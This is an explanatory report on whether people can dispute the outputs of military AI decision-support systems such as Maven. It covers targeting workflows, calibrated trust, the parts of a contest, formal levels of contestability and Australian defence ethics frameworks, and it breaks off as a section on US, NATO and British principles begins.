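# Contestability of AI-supported military decisions in trust frameworks

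## What are AI-supported military decisions, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI-supported military decision is one that a person in the armed forces formally makes with the help of software that labels objects in an image, ranks possible targets, summarises intelligence reports, forecasts an enemy's movements or drafts a plan. This software is called a decision support system, and what it produces, its output, can be wrong. A decision process has contestability if a person can dispute an output with evidence or reasons, and someone with the power to change the result decides the dispute. Governments and alliances publish trust frameworks, sets of principles, requirements or tests intended to make reliance on AI justified. A government can promise accuracy and human oversight in such a framework without giving anyone a working way to dispute a particular output at the time.

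### Advice and weapons

Militaries used decision support long before machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A programmer wrote the formula, the same input always yields the same answer, and anyone who doubts the answer can redo the calculation.

Machine learning largely removes that last possibility. As the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in the observations that open *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned, a learning system identifies a missile by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. Nobody wrote the rule down, so someone who doubts the result has no calculation to redo. The outputs have also expanded from description to prediction and advice. The ICRC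 contrasts a plain description (this vehicle is an armoured fighting vehicle) with a prediction, at 85% confidence, that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, followed by advice to strike it with long-range artillery. The single figure covers the vehicle's type, side and intentions together, and the advice to fire has no confidence figure.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A decision support system only gives advice, and a person has to act before anything happens. Policy has closely followed this distinction. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapon systems but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think this gap rests on a mistaken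 presumption that advice leaves human judgement intact. Nadibaidze and colleagues are likewise wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the person's role, when in some cases the software appears to weaken it.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main system of this kind grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone video automatically. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then became the main industry partner. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, "Maven" is correctly the name of the whole programme, including its image-recognition models, while the Maven Smart System is the platform on which people use the results. Most reporting calls both "Maven".

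A Maven user sees a map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, with objects of interest marked by models. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) describes yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let analysts query the data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

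Use of the Maven Smart System has spread fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September. An agreement of 1 October then opened it to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Stanley said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in that year's war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell.

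These are all measures of speed, volume or demand, not of how often the outputs were right. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing analytical rigour, but it doesn't give the error rate needed to support that claim.

### One target, from sensor to assessment

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case that shows where the software is used. The intelligence includes satellite images of concealed vehicles at a site, intercepted communications between enemy commanders, and social media posts by nearby civilians about unusual military movement. Several steps in the case match what the Pentagon has publicly shown of Maven.

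Formally, the targeting process starts well before anyone looks at vehicles. In a student guide to targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list the commander's objectives first, then the development and prioritisation of targets, an analysis of the available means, and the commander's decision. The last of the six phases in their doctrine is combat assessment (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018).

The first steps in our vehicle example are collection and detection, and AI is already used for both. CSIS, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that US Central Command's version of Maven took in data from 179 sources in 2024. Models search this data and label what they find, and an analyst reviews the labels. In our example, the system then adds the site to a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of collateral damage (the expected harm to nearby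 civilians and civilian property).

Someone now nominates the target, and other people check it. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives the steps as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. In vetting, staff check whether the intelligence behind the nomination is sound. In validation, they check whether a strike would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives. Things that carry restrictions go on separate lists. People do these checks, but in this case they would be reading sources, confidence levels and damage estimates that the system had put together.

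Next, a targeting analyst asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft or artillery with munitions. Maven can compare the options by distance, fuel and time to strike. Then new intelligence shows that the vehicles are about to leave, so the analyst asks for options that use only what is already in position. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, which raises the damage estimate. The authorising commander and a military lawyer must quickly weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians, using figures the system produced moments earlier.

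If the commander approves, a user can order the strike and watch its effects in the same interface, where analysts also store their damage assessments. Every step now runs through software, but people still make the legal judgement and approve the strike.

Putting all this on one platform reduces manual work, which Probasco describes as full of inefficiencies and openings for error. Stanley recalls people carrying detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Yet each transfer also gave a person a chance to notice something odd in the data. The ICRC wants users to be able to cross-check an output against another source, which is harder if that source reaches them through the same platform.

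### Beyond air strikes

AI supports many military decisions besides targeting, which gets the most attention and accounts for most of the public evidence. The ICRC's list includes decisions on whom to detain and for how long, and advice on military strategy. Nadibaidze and colleagues add maintenance, logistics and personnel management. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) mentions routing forces and deciding the order in which the wounded receive medical care. Maven now serves several of these purposes. Marines file their situation reports through it, and officials told Terrill's outlet that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Stanley has named supply chains, readiness and budgeting as further uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

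Militaries outside the United States also use such systems. Kahn and colleagues cite Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. They also cite Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data and generate recommendations from it.

The uses differ in whether people can still correct a decision after acting on it, which matters a great deal for contestability. Nobody can undo a strike, but a detention can end early, a supply plan can change the following week, and a soldier whom the software ranked too low can ask for a review.

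### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness consists of the properties, in the system and in the organisation around it, that justify relying on it. A soldier may trust a poor system because it looks polished, or distrust a good one after a single bad day. That Maven has 100,000 users is at most evidence that people trust it, and perhaps not even that, since people use plenty of software because their unit does. Judging whether it is trustworthy would require error rates from realistic conditions and some assurance about the organisation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that militaries qualify operators, certify units regularly and keep records of system flaws and user mistakes.

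Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how often the system is right in the conditions at hand. Accuracy can change with those conditions. Suppose a model labels 100 objects in open desert as missile launchers, and 95 of them are. An analyst gets used to passing the labels on. Her unit then moves to wooded country in winter, where the same model is right about 70 times in 100, but the labels look the same on her screen. For every 100 labels, she now passes on about 30 false launchers instead of 5 if she keeps accepting them all, and discards about 70 real ones if she rejects them all.

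With calibrated trust, she treats each label in the woods as having a three-in-ten chance of being false and asks for a second source before passing it on. Suppose that source is right nine times in ten, whether or not the launcher is real. Out of 100 labels, 63 of the 70 real launchers and 3 of the 30 false ones pass the check, so about 95% of the labels she passes on are again correct. However, she misses 7 real launchers and needs 100 extra checks. The result also holds only if the second source errs independently of the model, which it will not do if both depend on the same blurred image. Calibration alone does not settle how much accuracy is enough, since 95% may be enough for pointing a camera but far too low for firing a missile.

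Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. CSET warns that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data. A change to the system itself can be harder to spot than a change in the weather. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions until the spring of 2026, when the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and vendors had to remove the model, a step Anthropic challenged in court. A replacement model has different error rates even if the interface stays the same, and users can't learn those rates from their experience with the old model.

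### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The usual reassurance is that a human remains "in the loop", meaning that a person must act before an AI output takes effect. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). This promise is meaningful because it gives someone the chance to say no. It also fits the ICRC's position that only humans can make the judgements that the law of armed conflict requires, such as whether the civilian harm expected from an attack would be excessive.

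But the phrase establishes only that a person is present, not what they can inspect, how long they have, whether they know where the system tends to fail, or what happens after they object. The ICRC describes a "rubber stamp" trap, in which a system merges into one output many analytical steps that each once involved a person, and the human at the end can only approve or reject the whole. Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the related point that the commander chooses among options the system has already selected. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, can make these problems worse.

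The time people have for each decision can be estimated. Probasco reports that army leaders hope firing units with Maven will make a thousand decisions in an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people did only this, each decision would get, on average, 72 seconds of one person's attention.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that gathers the data could give people more time to think about each target, or it could equally lead them to take on more targets. Commanders decide which of these happens, and there can be a human in the loop in either case.

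### Who might want to dispute an output

Within the armed forces, an analyst might contest the AI's output because they know a site well enough to see that a label is wrong. An operator, the person at the sensor or the weapon, may have a live picture that no longer matches the nomination. A commander may accept all the facts but reject the ranking. A legal adviser may doubt the damage estimate or whether the building is a military objective.

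Allies may not share the same concepts. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, records a US reservation that the United States defines "target" more narrowly than NATO does, so an American officer and an allied one could disagree about a target nomination before they consider the evidence. They may also have different evidence, because Maven can restrict data by role and clearance. These restrictions are sensible for security, but they mean that a person may receive an output without the material needed to question it.

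The people a decision is about may also want to dispute it. A service member may want to dispute a ranking that affects a posting or promotion. A detainee may want to dispute the assessment that keeps them in custody, and has time to do so but may lack the information. A civilian living near the vehicles in the woods cannot dispute the decision beforehand. Afterwards, a survivor or relative can tell investigators what the building was and who was in it, but may well never learn that software helped choose it as a target.

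## What does it mean to contest an AI output?

Contesting an AI output means disputing it with someone who can change the result. Researchers disagree about who can do this. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, include human operators, the people a decision is about, and third parties. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider only the person the decision is about, and define contestability as information that person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision be reversed. The broader usage suits armed forces better because most of the people who can object before a strike are staff.

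### Five parts, removed one at a time

In a hypothetical case, software marks a warehouse as in military use and adds it to a list of possible targets. An intelligence officer has reason to think that the army unit that once rented the warehouse has moved out. To contest the output, she needs notice of it, grounds for disputing it, a channel for the dispute, a reviewer with authority over the result, and a result that can still change.

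She needs notice before she can contest the output. If the warehouse appears as one pin among hundreds on a map, and nothing shows that a model classified it, she may know all about the lease and never connect it to the pin. She also has to know that a procedure for objecting exists. Civilian governments have failed to give this kind of notice. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that some US states failed to tell people about algorithmic decisions affecting them or how to appeal.

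If her screen shows only a score of 0.92, she has notice but no grounds. She can say that she disagrees, but she can't give a reviewer any evidence to weigh. Grounds might be the date on a record, a recent photograph or a known weakness of the model, and they needn't prove her right. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that is enough to start a review from evidence that is enough to overturn a decision, and they require only the first for contestability. A doubt about the lease might justify keeping the warehouse off the list for an hour, but not removing it permanently.

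There can also be no channel for contesting the output. She has last week's photograph, but the software offers only "approve" and "reject" buttons, and only someone else can use them. She can mention the photograph to a friend in the operations room, but whether that works depends on the friend. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey of 519 social media users by Myers West, in which many of the 230 who had appealed a moderation decision had difficulty, often because the platform gave no instructions.

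If her objection goes to a help desk that can log it but cannot hold the nomination, she has a channel for objecting but no reviewer with authority. The reviewer also needs the authority to correct an error everywhere it occurs. Over four years, an Australian government system known as "robodebt" matched welfare payments to tax returns and automatically raised debts against people. A tribunal could cancel individual debts, and it did so for some people on grounds that applied to the whole scheme. Thousands of others never contested their debts, and the scheme continued until a class action led the government to concede that it was unlawful.

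Finally, the reviewer may agree with her only after the bomb has fallen, when the result can no longer change. For a strike, the other four parts must therefore be completed before then. The law can also prevent the result from changing. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes six US cases against online platforms in which the claimants had full evidence about the algorithms but lost because a statute shields platforms from liability.

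Stewart arrives at a similar list by classifying the ways contestation fails. He adds the failure of a forum without standards, where the reviewer can refuse any objection for any reason and nobody knows what would succeed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds impartiality and defined timelines. These matter a great deal, but they are probably better treated as measures of a contest's quality than as parts of its definition. An officer who nominated the warehouse and then rules on the objection has a stake in the answer, but the objection can still succeed.

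### Explanation, override, oversight, accountability and recourse

People most often confuse contestability with explanation. An explanation shows the officer why the warehouse scored 0.92, while contesting the score means questioning whether it was right. Stewart gives the example of a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They may understand the decision perfectly and still have no way to check the calculation, compare it with similar cases or produce evidence against it.

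He tested the difference on 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025, in fields such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. Among the resolved cases, claimants with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and claimants without it in 1 of 11. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Claimants with access succeeded 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none, and all four claimants who had detailed explanations but no access lost.

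These figures can't show that access causes success, as Stewart stresses. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and courts may grant access more readily when a case looks strong. Stewart also did all the coding himself, and in borderline cases he counted claimants as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim, which is a sign of a good case. None of the fields was military. The study does support the modest point that an explanation can be thorough and still give its recipient nothing to base an argument on.

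Override is the power to reject or stop an output, with or without giving reasons. A commander who removes the warehouse from the list settles the matter alone, and nobody has to answer an argument. Override and contestation can each exist without the other. The commander may be free to reject any output while the officer who knows about the lease has no way to reach him, or the officer may be unable to stop a nomination but entitled to have it reviewed. An override without reasons also leaves the outdated entry in place, so the same nomination could appear again the next week.

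Oversight is supervision of a system by people whose job is to watch it and who choose what to look at. They can do it well without anyone raising a dispute, but may still miss a site that an outsider would have asked about. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, asks under what conditions of oversight and contestability people may delegate judgements to such systems, treating the two as separate.

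Accountability concerns who answers for the outcome. A force can investigate and punish an officer for a wrongful strike even if nobody could have challenged the target nomination beforehand. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) compiles 245 questions for assessing AI risk from seven frameworks, standards and laws. Of these, 57 concern accountability and 4 concern contestability, and those 4 came from only two of the seven sources. The other sources mostly left contestability implicit under transparency or fairness. These counts are evidence of how much attention the drafters gave each topic, not of how important it is.

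Recourse means changing oneself to obtain a different decision. For example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have secured an interview, and completes one. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision and assumes the model is right, from contestability, which concerns a past decision suspected to be wrong. For the warehouse, recourse would mean the tenants working out which of their lorries look military and parking them elsewhere. That might save them, but it puts the burden of the system's error on the people endangered by it.

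Huang and Grote also distinguish contestability from justifying a model as a whole, which depends on the model's track record. A commander who answers the officer's objection by saying that the system is right 95% of the time has justified using it in general, but has not addressed whether it is right about the warehouse.

### An end or a means?

In 2019 the Australian government published a discussion paper proposing eight AI ethics principles. The seventh was contestability, which means that when an algorithm affects a person, there must be an efficient process for challenging its use or output. Lyons and colleagues believe this was the first AI ethics framework to make contestability a principle of its own. They read the 116 responses that the government published and analysed the 65 that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or related terms.

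The respondents agreed that contestability protects individuals against more powerful decision makers, but disagreed on whether it is an end in itself. Some thought it was, and a couple of these called the power to contest important decisions fundamental to democracy. Others valued it only for what it achieves. The Australian Academy of Science and the Australian National University wrote that transparency, explainability and contestability matter "precisely to the extent that they contribute to accountability". The Gradient Institute, a research organisation, described contestability as an opportunity for people to exercise their autonomy.

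Lyons and colleagues make a practical argument for treating contestability as a separate principle, though they don't settle the dispute. If contestability is just one way of achieving transparency, an organisation can publish an explanation and declare itself transparent without offering appeals. The frameworks that Lee and colleagues examined leave room for this, since they mostly cover contestability under other headings without naming it.

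The disagreement has consequences for armed forces. If contestability matters only because it reduces errors, challenges by well-informed staff may be enough, and a force could reasonably limit them when the errors they catch do not justify the burden. If it also matters in itself, the people living near the warehouse have a claim to be heard that internal checking cannot satisfy.

Most respondents imagined a review after the fact, much like the review of a human decision. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, argued that the right to human review should apply even where a human made the final decision with AI assistance, which is the usual military arrangement. A defence ethics group at the University of New South Wales worried that many objections at once could block decision-making. The respondents were organisations and individuals who chose to write in, mostly universities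 and companies, and no one tested their proposals. Lyons and colleagues warn that these opinions don't represent the public.

### Four ways for a decision to be wrong

"The decision was wrong" can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally distinguishes these meanings. Its examples are loans and accusations of cheating in exams, but the definitions also apply to the warehouse case.

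The decision maker cares about something that nobody can observe directly, in this case whether the warehouse is in military use. Let y be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. The *normatively correct* decision is to nominate the site if y = 1 and to leave it alone if y = 0. "Normatively correct" here means correct under the decision maker's own rule, whether or not that rule is morally sound.

Since y is hidden, the decision maker relies on features x, such as the registered tenant or the number of vehicles. Let p(x) be the true probability that a site with those features is in military use. The decision maker chooses a threshold, τ, which sets the accepted risk of error. The *epistemically correct* decision is to nominate the site if p(x) > τ. Such a decision can still be normatively wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, it is epistemically correct to nominate every site whose true probability is 0.92,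 although 8 in 100 of those sites are not in military use.

Nobody knows p(x) either. A model estimates it from recorded features, which may differ from the true ones. The *actual decision* is to nominate the site if this estimate exceeds τ. Errors can therefore come from the model, the recorded features or both.

From these definitions Freiesleben and colleagues derive four levels of contestability, from the strongest ground for reversal to the weakest:

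- Normative contestability: the actual decision does not match y.
- Epistemic contestability: the actual decision does not match what the true features warrant.
- Somewhere contestability: the model leads to an epistemically wrong decision for some case with features close to this one.
- Somewhere inaccuracy: the model's probability is off for some close case, whether or not that changes any decision.

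If the record is accurate, an epistemically wrong decision implies both of the weaker levels, because every case is in its own neighbourhood. The reverse doesn't follow. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so finding one nearby is only weak evidence about this case.

This scheme has the advantage of holding decision makers to standards they have already accepted, but it leaves out objections to the standards themselves. A legal adviser who thinks that 0.90 is too low, or that a strike would be unlawful even if soldiers do use the warehouse, is making a serious objection that fits none of the four levels.

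### Why common explanations point only to a nearby error

Software can generate several kinds of explanation for a model's output. A counterfactual is a similar case that would have received a different decision. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) samples the model's outputs for similar cases and fits a linear formula to them, which shows whether each feature raises or lowers the result. An Anchor is a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost always stays the same for similar cases.

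People use these explanations to find conflicts with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a standard set of 1,000 German credit records and found an applicant whom it rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for 1,382. Asking for slightly more money shouldn't turn a no into a yes, so the model has made a mistake, but the conflict alone doesn't show whether the mistake is the rejection at 1,344 or the acceptance at 1,382.

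A small example, slightly adapted from their proof, makes the same point exact. The true probability is x, between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it produces a yes when x is between 0.25 and 0.75. A case at 0.20 gets a no and a case at 0.26 gets a yes. Cases this similar should be treated alike, so the counterfactual correctly exposes an inconsistency. But the right answer for both is no, so the decision at 0.20 was correct.

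LIME does no better. For a case at x = 0.60, it shows that the model's estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise. The estimate is badly wrong here, at 0.90 for x = 0.55 when the true value is 0.55. Yet the model correctly decides yes for every case within 0.1 of this one.

In their Anchors example, a person has a value of 0.55, and someone knows that values below 0.5 should mean no. The Anchor shows that the model produces a yes everywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, which conflicts with that rule. The model is wrong at 0.49 but right about the person at 0.55. The example works only because the rule does not cover 0.55. If a sound rule covers the case and contradicts the decision, the decision is wrong and the objector does not need an Anchor to show it. An officer is in that stronger position if they can prove that a patrol found the warehouse empty this morning and that an empty building is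 not in military use.

Huang and Grote are less critical of counterfactuals. Suppose an applicant would have been offered an interview had he been white, with everything else unchanged. The decision then depended on something that should never count, and they think this is enough to demand a review, however far the counterfactual is from the actual case. The equivalent for the warehouse would be a score that drops below the threshold when the owner's name is replaced with one from another ethnic group. They see practical limits, since the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of forbidden features, and an institution can choose to show only harmless counterfactuals. Their position on when to reopen a decision is largely compatible with what Freiesleben and colleagues say about when to overturn one.

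### Evidence that can overturn a result

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that do bear on the decision itself: wrong input values, disagreement among equally good models, and overruling evidence. Suppose the warehouse scores 0.92 for military use against a threshold of 0.90.

The officer first checks the inputs. The record lists the tenant as an army transport unit, but the entry is 14 months old, and she can show that the lease has ended and a food wholesaler has moved in. She corrects the entry, runs the model again and gets 0.35. According to the theorem for this kind of evidence, the original decision is epistemically contestable if she can prove the true values, if they produce a different decision, and if the model decides correctly. The last condition is demanding, but a decision maker who denies it is questioning the model they rely on. Taken at face value,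 the new score means that about one in three sites like this is in military use. That is far too few for a nomination, though it doesn't prove that this warehouse is civilian.

To make this argument, she needs to see the recorded values and run the model on different ones, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access. She cannot make the argument if the system shows her only the score.

Someone can also contest an output by showing that comparable models give different results. Training a model involves choices with no single right answer, including the random numbers that start the process. The same developers, using the same data and methods, could have produced many other models that perform about equally well. Suppose they train 100 of these and run them all on the uncorrected record. The warehouse scores above the threshold in 62 of them and below it in 38.

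Given the recorded features, the correct decision is either to nominate or not to nominate. If nominating is correct, 38 of the 100 models are wrong; otherwise, 62 are. The estimated lower bound on the chance that a model drawn at random from this process decides wrongly is therefore 0.38.

The theorem holds only if the recorded values are accurate and the model in use is effectively a random draw from the process that produced the others. If the decision maker has good reason to think the chosen model is better than the rest, the bound does not apply. The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few models. The 0.38 is the minimum rate at which this way of building models would misjudge whether the recorded features justify a nomination, not the probability that the warehouse is civilian.

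The spread of the scores also matters. If the 38 models all give 0.89, the warehouse is a borderline case. If they give 0.20, the training process leaves the answer very uncertain, and a reviewer has much better reason to distrust the 0.92.

The officer can't combine her two arguments, because the first assumes the model is right and the second assumes the record is right. She can offer them as alternatives. If the entry is wrong, the corrected score is 0.35, and if it is right, equally good models still disagree. Better still, she can run all 100 models on the corrected entry. If 97 of them now score the warehouse below the threshold, the case for dropping it no longer depends on which model the developers chose.

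Overruling evidence concerns something the model never considered. Suppose the record is accurate and the models agree, but a liaison officer knows that an aid agency took over the whole building last week, and the system has no field for that. Nobody can rerun the model with the new fact, so a person has to judge how far that fact lowers the probability of military use, and the objector has to persuade them. Freiesleben and colleagues base this on the principle that beliefs should take account of all available evidence. They also offer a theorem that ideal predictions based on more evidence lead, on average, to no more normatively wrong decisions than those based on less.

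The proof of that theorem, however, works only for a threshold of 0.5. Take 200 sites that each have a 0.92 probability of military use. With a threshold of 0.90, the system nominates them all and is wrong about 16. New evidence then splits them into 100 sites at 0.99 and 100 at 0.85, and the system drops the second group. Wrong nominations fall from 16 to 1, but the system now misses 85 sites that are in military use, so total errors rise from 16 to 86. On average, extra evidence can't increase the total if errors are weighted as the threshold implies. A threshold of 0.90 makes sense for someone who regards a wrong nomination as nine times as bad as a missed one, and with that weighting the total falls from 144 to 94. The argument for hearing overruling evidence still holds, but a commander who counts every error equally could see the challenges as making things worse.

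All of this is theory, illustrated with credit data. Freiesleben and colleagues did not test, in lending or in war, whether people given such evidence win more of the disputes they should win.

### From lending to targeting

A loan applicant who receives a rejection knows her own income and can send in a payslip to challenge the decision. In military targeting, the person who has the evidence to challenge a decision is not the person who knows about it. A wholesaler knows what is in the warehouse where he works, but nobody tells him that it is on a target list. The staff officer who can see the list has probably never been to the town.

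This split affects some kinds of evidence more than others. Disagreement among models requires no local knowledge, so a staff officer could use it if the developers supplied the other models' results. She can only partly identify wrong input values, because she can see that an entry is 14 months old but needs local knowledge to tell what has changed in the town since then. People in the town hold most of the overruling evidence, which reaches her only if someone passes it on before the strike.

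The officer also has less reason to look for problems than the loan applicant, who wants the money. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which examines military decision support, warns that the way a system presents its recommendations may predispose people to take them for granted. So a lack of objections is weak evidence that a nomination was sound, because the wholesaler didn't know there was anything to object to and the officer may have seen nothing odd on her screen.

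The system's omissions are even harder to contest. Every loan applicant gets an answer, but a system that searches thousands of objects for missile launchers displays only the ones it finds. If it misses a launcher, nothing appears on anyone's screen, so no one is notified. An officer can dispute the omission only if she learns of the launcher from another source.

Huang and Grote set aside cases in which a person has the final say, because an objector then has to know what that person did with the model's recommendation. A commander might have approved the warehouse for reasons unrelated to the score, or might have corrected for the score's faults. Stewart partly answers this problem for advisory scores. If the score influenced the person, its weaknesses need explaining, and if it did not, one may ask why the organisation uses it.

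Finally, Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the two sides share a goal, as an honest borrower and a bank do when both want loans to go to people who will repay. They leave adversarial cases open. The assumption fits a staff officer and her commander fairly well, since neither wants to waste a strike on a food store. But if some of the people in the warehouse are fighters, they would also claim that the building was civilian, and they would use any advance notice to leave. Secrecy towards the people affected therefore has a military purpose, even though it also prevents the wholesaler from objecting.

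Detention and personnel decisions are closer to lending, because a detainee knows where he was on a given night and a soldier knows which courses she has completed.

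## What do trust frameworks for military AI say about contestability?

Official principles for military AI mostly include measures that would help someone contest an output, such as records and an off switch, but not a way to contest it. Australia has come closest to raising contestability explicitly. Its civilian AI principles include it, and a defence workshop asked whether it should also apply to the armed forces.

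### Australia's open question

In 2019, the discussion paper that Lyons and colleagues studied became a government framework that businesses and agencies adopt voluntarily. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) gives the final wording of the framework's contestability principle, which covers significant effects on communities, groups and the environment as well as on individuals. Devitt and Copeland note that some critics doubt the value of the principles without policy and accountability behind them, and that police have used facial recognition without any ethical review.

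Also in 2019, Australia's military research agency, its air force and a defence research centre held a three-day workshop on ethical AI for 104 people from 45 organisations. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) sorts the results into five facets: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The facets contain twenty topics, including command, education, supply chains and explainability. Contestability is not one of them, but it comes up at the end of a discussion of misuse that is mostly about hacking and corrupted data. Participants said that Defence should consider how people could or should contest the use of AI in military decisions, and should tell the public where military and civilian practice differ.

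This is a request for a policy, and the report states that it does not represent Defence's official position. Devitt and colleagues give no reason for treating the two domains differently on contestability, but they do give reasons for other differences. National security may require Defence to withhold some data from the personnel the data describes, and participants doubted that the supply chain for military data could be as open as a civilian one. Secrecy doesn't explain why a staff officer with the right clearance should have no way to object, though it could explain why nobody tells the wholesaler that his warehouse is on a target list.

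The participants went further on accountability, where they wanted experts to be able to inspect evidence of how a system operates, citizens to understand it well enough to consent to its use or challenge it, and organisations to be able to "rewind" a decision after a bad outcome. These measures would give people grounds to object, but mostly after the event. Devitt and colleagues point out that decisions with good outcomes may escape scrutiny. If a strike on a wrongly listed building happened to hit fighters, people might never find the outdated record.

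A model's confidence score can be poor grounds for a decision. Many classifiers use a function called softmax, which converts the model's internal scores into values that add up to 1. Suppose a model has categories only for tanks, lorries and buses. Given an image of a combine harvester, it must still divide the full 1 among those three, and may well report a tank at 90%. Participants therefore wanted a second figure to indicate whether the model has a category for the object at all. Seeing the list of categories would give an officer a very strong reason to challenge the 90%, which the percentage alone does not provide.

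The workshop's method of choosing topics may have disadvantaged disputed ideas. Participants posted 84 hypotheses on an online platform, added evidence for or against them, and voted. To qualify, a hypothesis needed agreement from more than 80% of voters, more than two items of evidence, more than eleven contributors and an evidence score above 7. Opposing evidence cancelled out supporting evidence, so a hypothesis with good arguments on both sides scored close to zero. Only 56 of the 104 attendees used the platform, and the organisers also consulted Defence before finalising the topics. The absence of contestability from the twenty topics is therefore weak evidence that participants thought it unimportant.

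The report ends with tools for developers. They use a checklist to describe the military context, the decisions the AI supports, how it works with human operators, the frameworks they follow, the experts they employ and their testing. A risk matrix lists an owner and a timeline for each activity, and contractors on larger, riskier programmes write a legal and ethical assurance plan. A project team could enter "staff cannot dispute a nomination" in the matrix and make someone responsible for fixing it, but none of the checklist's main headings prompts them to.

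Devitt and Copeland write that Defence had not yet adopted its own AI governance framework. It may have been under little public pressure to do so. They cite a 2020 survey of over 2,500 Australians in which respondents trusted research institutions and defence organisations the most to use AI, and companies the least.

### Athena AI

An Australian company applied these methods while the workshop's organisers were still developing them. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022), an article with the same main title as the workshop report, describes the company's product, Athena AI. The software alerts the operator when it detects people or objects that nobody may attack, such as people surrendering, the wounded, non-combatants and buildings with protected symbols. The team began with scenarios by a former military legal officer. Workshops with lawyers,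 ethicists and human-factors experts then produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months.

An operator who doubts one of Athena's outputs has unusually good information for assessing it. The screen shows the AI's confidence level and the probability of blast damage. Developers can trace every neural network to its training data, its settings and its results on footage not used in training. Operators and commanders learn when to trust the system and when to cross-check it. But Roberson and colleagues do not describe what happens if the cross-check contradicts the output. They do not say whom the operator should tell, which source prevails or who can hold the attack in the meantime.

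The most dangerous mistake for software that warns people not to attack protected targets is a missing warning. If Athena fails to detect a faded red crescent on a roof, the operator has no output to dispute, as with the missed missile launcher. A force using such software would need a rule that the absence of an alert never counts as clearance to attack.

The article is a short reflection by people from the company, the research centre that worked with it, and a law school. They made improved ethical decision making a core measure of the project's success but report no measurements of it.

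### Records, off switches and human judgement

The United States, NATO and Britain each have official principles for military AI. None of the three sets includes contestability by name, though each contains something close to it.

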